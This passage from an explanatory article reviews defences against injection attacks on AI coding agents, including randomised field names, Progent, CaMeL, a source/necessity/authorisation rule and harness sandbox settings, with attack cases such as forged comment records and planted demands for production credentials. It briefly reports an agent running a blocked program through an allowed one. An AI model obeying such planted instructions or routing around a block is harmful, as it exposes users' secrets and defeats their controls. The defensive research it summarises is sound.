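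Nakibly and Babo therefore advise projects to keep a list of the hidden markers and template comments they rely on and to investigate any others. A template comment only needs to match the listed text, because an outsider who copies it exactly adds nothing new. If a marker records an approval, the project also needs to check who posted it.

Neither filter affects a visible lie or a forged comment in plain view. Against forged records, Choi and colleagues tested a method that gives the model a way to recognise genuine fields:

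1. The harness generates a short random string while the agent is running.
2. It adds the string to the name of each genuine field, such as the one for a comment's author.
3. It tells the model to trust only fields whose names contain the string.
4. An outsider who wrote a comment earlier could not have known the string, so a forged field lacks it.

In a JSON test of six models, randomising field names reduced the success rate of forgeries from 31.3–43.3% to at most 3.0%. The benefit was smaller in the full agent tests, where the success rate fell from 49.1% to 28.7%. The attacks that still worked added a false entry to a list that the agent processed as a whole, for example to calculate a total. The agent included the entry without looking at any particular field name.

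This defence also needs data with named fields. The tools that fetch GitHub comments can return plain text instead, so a harness would have to make sure the agent received the structured version.

In the JSON tests, removing punctuation that could imitate a new record was about as effective as randomised names, but it damaged legitimate content such as web addresses and file paths. The models' accuracy without an attack fell from 81.2–84.8% to 67.9–72.3%. Source code depends on the same punctuation, so the loss could be greater for a coding agent.

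Even a perfect record of who wrote a message doesn't show what that author is allowed to request, and the backend attack exploited this weakness. Fu and colleagues therefore propose tracking each message's source and limiting which actions the message may influence, but they did not build or test such a system.

### Checking whether the source may ask for this

Progent, one of the systems that Choi and colleagues tested, uses a program outside the model to check each proposed tool call against a set of rules and block any call they don't allow. The rules specify which tools the agent may use and can restrict the values it passes to them. For example, a rule that payments may go only to known accounts would stop a payment to a forged account number, even if the attack had deceived the model. Progent reduced successful data injections to 22.2%. The attacks it missed show how hard it is to write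 rules that cover every value an attacker might change.

CaMeL instead controls how information from outsiders can affect the agent's actions:

1. A main model reads the user's request and trusted data, and decides which tools to call. It never reads outsiders' text directly.
2. A second, quarantined model reads outsiders' text and extracts the values that the task needs, such as a date. It can't call any tools.
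3. The surrounding software labels each value with its source and passes the label on to anything derived from that value.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks whether the policy allows values from those sources to be used in that way.

With the two models separated, 25.0% of data injections still succeeded, because the quarantined model could misread a forged record and pass a false value to the main model. Adding the labels reduced the rate only to 23.1%, because a software bug dropped them when the quarantined model extracted a value. The strict version stopped all 108 attacks. It also tracks indirect influence, as when an outsider's value determines which action the agent takes but isn't part of that action.

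| Defence on GPT-5.2 | Data injections that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Randomised field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL, strict version | 0% | 36.5% |

Strict CaMeL completed fewer than half as many tasks as the undefended agent. Randomised names and Progent lowered task completion by only three and five percentage points respectively, but at least one attack in five still succeeded against each. Progent stopped only seven more attacks than randomised names, which is too few to show that it is better. The two might work well together, since randomised names help the model recognise real data and Progent restricts what it can do with false data, but Choi and colleagues tested them separately.

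None of these tasks involved writing software. Strict tracking could hinder a coding agent even more, because a repair normally has to depend on a stranger's description of the bug. Randomised names might hinder it less, since they don't restrict how the agent uses a genuine comment once it knows who wrote it.

Xu and colleagues, who built the helpful websites that eventually ask for something harmful, propose a check before each sensitive action. Their rule for allowing an action a is:

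Allow(a) = SrcOK(a) ∧ Nec(a) ∧ Auth(a)

The symbol ∧ means "and", so the action has to pass all three tests:

- SrcOK(a) is true if the action originates from the user or a system rule, or if the user has explicitly endorsed it.
- Nec(a) is true if no safe way of achieving the user's goal avoids the action.
- Auth(a) is true if a permission table allows whoever originated the action to request that type of operation. Anything not in the table is forbidden.

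In one scenario, an agent has already connected two business systems when it finds an instruction on a website to load more software. The instruction fails the source test because it comes from the website. The software is unnecessary because the systems are already exchanging data. The instruction also fails the authorisation test because, under the company's permission table, an outside website can't change the software that connects the company's systems. The agent should refuse to load the software and report that the connection works.

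Xu and colleagues put the rule, the list of sensitive operations and the permission table in the agent's standing instructions. The attack's success rate then fell from 85.7% to zero with Codex and from 67.9% to zero with ZCode, and both agents completed all 56 tasks. The other four defences they tried did worse overall, but these were simplified versions written as instructions, so their version of CaMeL, for example, is not comparable with the system that Choi and colleagues tested.

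Xu and colleagues designed every scenario so that the agent could finish without the harmful action, which makes the perfect score less impressive. A model that applied the necessity test correctly would have rejected every attack without the other two tests. They also did not pair the attacks with similar legitimate requests, as Fu and colleagues did, so the results give little evidence of how often the rule would block necessary work. The attackers didn't adapt their websites to the defence either.

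The rule also relies on the model to answer the questions correctly. An agent could get the source wrong by mistaking a stranger's comment for a maintainer's, or get the necessity wrong by believing a false technical claim. A harness could make the check more reliable by taking the source from the hosting site's records and enforcing the permission table in ordinary software. Necessity would still require judgement, because it depends on how the task can be done.

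### Limiting what a deceived agent can do

Many harnesses already include protections that work even if the agent is deceived. In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), a different team from that of *Beyond the Payload*, measured nine security settings in six harnesses: Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, Copilot, Qwen Code and gptme. They wrote 23 coding tasks and planted false requirements in the project's files, tools and connected services. In one task, the maintenance notes falsely described emptying a job queue as necessary for a repair.

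The researchers ran each task ten times per setting with the same model, GLM-5.2, for 2,500 trials in all. They counted how many of the attacker's intended effects occurred and how many checks on the user's task passed. The percentages below are shares of those effects and checks, not of trials. They cover only harnesses that allowed a comparison.

| Protection | Attack effects, protection off | Attack effects, protection on | Task checks passed, off | Task checks passed, on |
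|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model reviews permission requests | 95.6% | 29.2% | 95.4% | 77.1% |
| No or limited network access | 57.1% | 0.8% | 90.9% | 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% | 0.8% | 69.8% | 35.8% |
| List of allowed commands | 98.1% | 50.0% | 99.2% | 97.7% |
| List of banned commands | 41.7% | 1.3% | 94.6% | 99.8% |
| Limits on which files the agent can use | 95.0% | 46.9% | 81.6% | 81.9% |
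| Limits on external tools | 82.2% | 54.2% | 73.3% | 73.9% |
| Treating the project as untrusted | 75.3% | 40.3% | 100% | 80.0% |
| Filter for injected instructions (gptme only) | 26.7% | 23.3% | 85.0% | 83.1% |

The table doesn't rank the protections, because the tasks and attacks differed between them. A list of banned commands appears to work far better than a list of allowed commands, but attackers could get around it by using a command that isn't on it.

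Protections disrupt legitimate work when they block actions a task needs. Network isolation stopped almost every attack, but some tasks required the agent to download packages, and 161 of the 162 additional failures involved network access that the task needed. Read-only mode prevented agents from making changes that users had requested. Limits on files caused almost no disruption overall, because most legitimate work took place within the permitted folders.

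A protection can also help the agent finish its task. An attacker presented copying a signing key into reports as a validation step, and a list of banned commands stopped Qwen Code and Copilot from doing it. This also made their reports correct, because the reports had been invalid with the key in them.

Settings with the same purpose differed in strength. Limits on files reduced attack effects from 100% to zero in Codex, but left them at 97.5% in Claude Code. In one Qwen Code trial, the list of allowed commands blocked a harmful program, but the agent then ran it through an allowed program. Zhu and colleagues therefore advise harness makers to test every route to a protected operation.

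The effect of treating a project as untrusted also varied by harness. Gemini CLI would not start, which accounts for the entire fall in completed task checks. In the other four harnesses, the rate of attack effects fell from 75.8% to 50.4%, and the agents still passed every task check.

These results come from one model in simulated environments, so the absolute rates may not apply elsewhere. The comparison between settings is more useful because the task and model stayed the same. In the permission-review test, the reviewer was a second model, so the result doesn't show how well people review such requests.

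Users also have to switch many of these protections on. Zhu and colleagues checked 40 harnesses for ten types of security setting, a total of 400 combinations. They confirmed that the setting existed in 205, and in 109 of those it was off by default, though one of the ten settings, automatic approval, is safer off. Another 112 combinations remained unclear, including more than half of those in closed-source products.

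For an agent that runs inside a project, the most important limit is often the permissions on its access token. Nakibly and Babo recommend setting these explicitly. An agent that labels issues needs to read issues and add labels, but not to change code or merge pull requests. A job that an outsider can start should also have no access to the project's secrets, and the agent should have a command line only if its task requires one. With these limits, an attacker who deceives the agent might cause it to apply a wrong label instead of stealing a key.

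None of these studies measured the drawbacks of narrow tokens. For labelling, the drawbacks should be small, because the agent loses only permissions it never needed. A coding agent has to write code, but it can propose changes while only a maintainer has permission to merge them. A narrow token may still not be enough if the agent can alter files that a more privileged job later trusts, as may have happened at Cline.

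Anyone who can influence a triage agent can influence its verdict, so Nakibly and Babo argue that a model's verdict "should never open a security gate alone". The gate should also require something an outsider can't write, such as a maintainer's label or a check result that only the project can set.

It is safer to let the agent's verdict block an issue than to let it admit one. If the agent wrongly reports that an issue is dangerous, a maintainer loses some time reviewing it, but a harmful issue wrongly reported as safe lets the attacker in. An attacker could still try to cause many false alarms, so the project needs a way to handle them, but that is a smaller problem than admitting a harmful issue automatically.

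### Protecting the agent in the date test

In the date-test example, a stranger's issue truthfully describes a failing test but falsely claims that the test needs production credentials. A detector would probably let the issue through because the false claim reads like honest setup advice, and removing hidden comments wouldn't help because the claim is visible.

Confirming the author would show that an outsider wrote the false sentence, but the same outsider also wrote the accurate bug description the agent needs.

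Xu and colleagues' rule lets the agent use the bug description and reject the demand for production credentials. The developer asked for a working date test, but only the stranger asked for the credentials, so the request fails the source test. It also fails the necessity test, because the agent can discover from the code that the date test never contacts a database. A sensible permission table wouldn't let someone who files an issue authorise the use of production keys.

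A blanket ban on reading credentials would also stop the attack without interfering with this repair. But it would block the same agent if the developer later asked it to do something that requires a key, such as deploying a new version.

The safest option is to run the agent on a machine that has no production credentials. Even if the agent believed everything in the issue, it would have no credentials to load. This is safer than relying on network isolation, because an agent without network access might still put credentials in a log or proposed change that somebody later publishes. The developer would lose nothing, since calculating a renewal date doesn't involve the live system. The agent might waste time looking for the credentials or report that it can't finish, and either would alert the developer to the false requirement.

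### Who should prevent these attacks?

Model developers, harness makers, code-hosting platforms and project owners can each provide some of these defences, but they disagree about who should. Anthropic said its review action was not hardened against prompt injection, and GitHub called a credential theft a known limitation, which left much of the risk with project owners.

The companies haven't been consistent, however. Anthropic patched Claude Code against Novee's attack, so it accepted responsibility for one weakness in its coding tools, but it said that resisting another was outside the product's design.

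There is a good argument for holding project owners responsible, because they decide which secrets and permissions to give an agent, and training the model cannot reduce the permissions of an overly powerful token. Most of Nakibly and Babo's recommendations are therefore for projects.

But project owners often follow the companies' own examples. Wang and colleagues found unsafe workflows that maintainers had copied from official GitHub and Google templates, and Meged's attacks worked on the AI companies' own projects with default settings. If those companies struggle to configure their agents safely, it is unrealistic to expect every volunteer maintainer to do better. Safer defaults would protect people who never read the security documentation.

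Harness makers also control things that a project owner can't, such as whether the model receives a reliable record of each author and whether an agent can merge code it never fetched. Zhu and colleagues want harness makers to publish which protections each version has, what they cover and whether they are on by default, and to show users the settings in force. Users can't reasonably take responsibility for a protection if outside researchers couldn't confirm that it exists.

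Platforms have the best evidence of who wrote something. GitHub records the account behind every comment, and by default it withholds a project's secrets from jobs that run on outsiders' pull requests. Withholding secrets from those jobs did not stop the attacks that began with an issue. Xu and colleagues think web platforms should also give agents machine-readable information about where content comes from. Their attack shows why an agent would still need to check what the source is allowed to request.

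Model developers have reduced the success rate of instruction injections to very low levels in some tests. Xu and colleagues suggest that developers also train models to distinguish checked information from authorised instructions. That would help with the date test, where the stranger describes the failure correctly but wrongly demands credentials. Training can't supply facts about a particular organisation, such as whether an agent may quote a private file in public.

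GitLost, in which an agent posted a private file in a public comment, shows how these responsibilities overlap. The organisation could have limited the agent's access, and GitHub could have blocked private material from public replies. Either change would have stopped the theft even if the model had treated the story about the sales executive as true.
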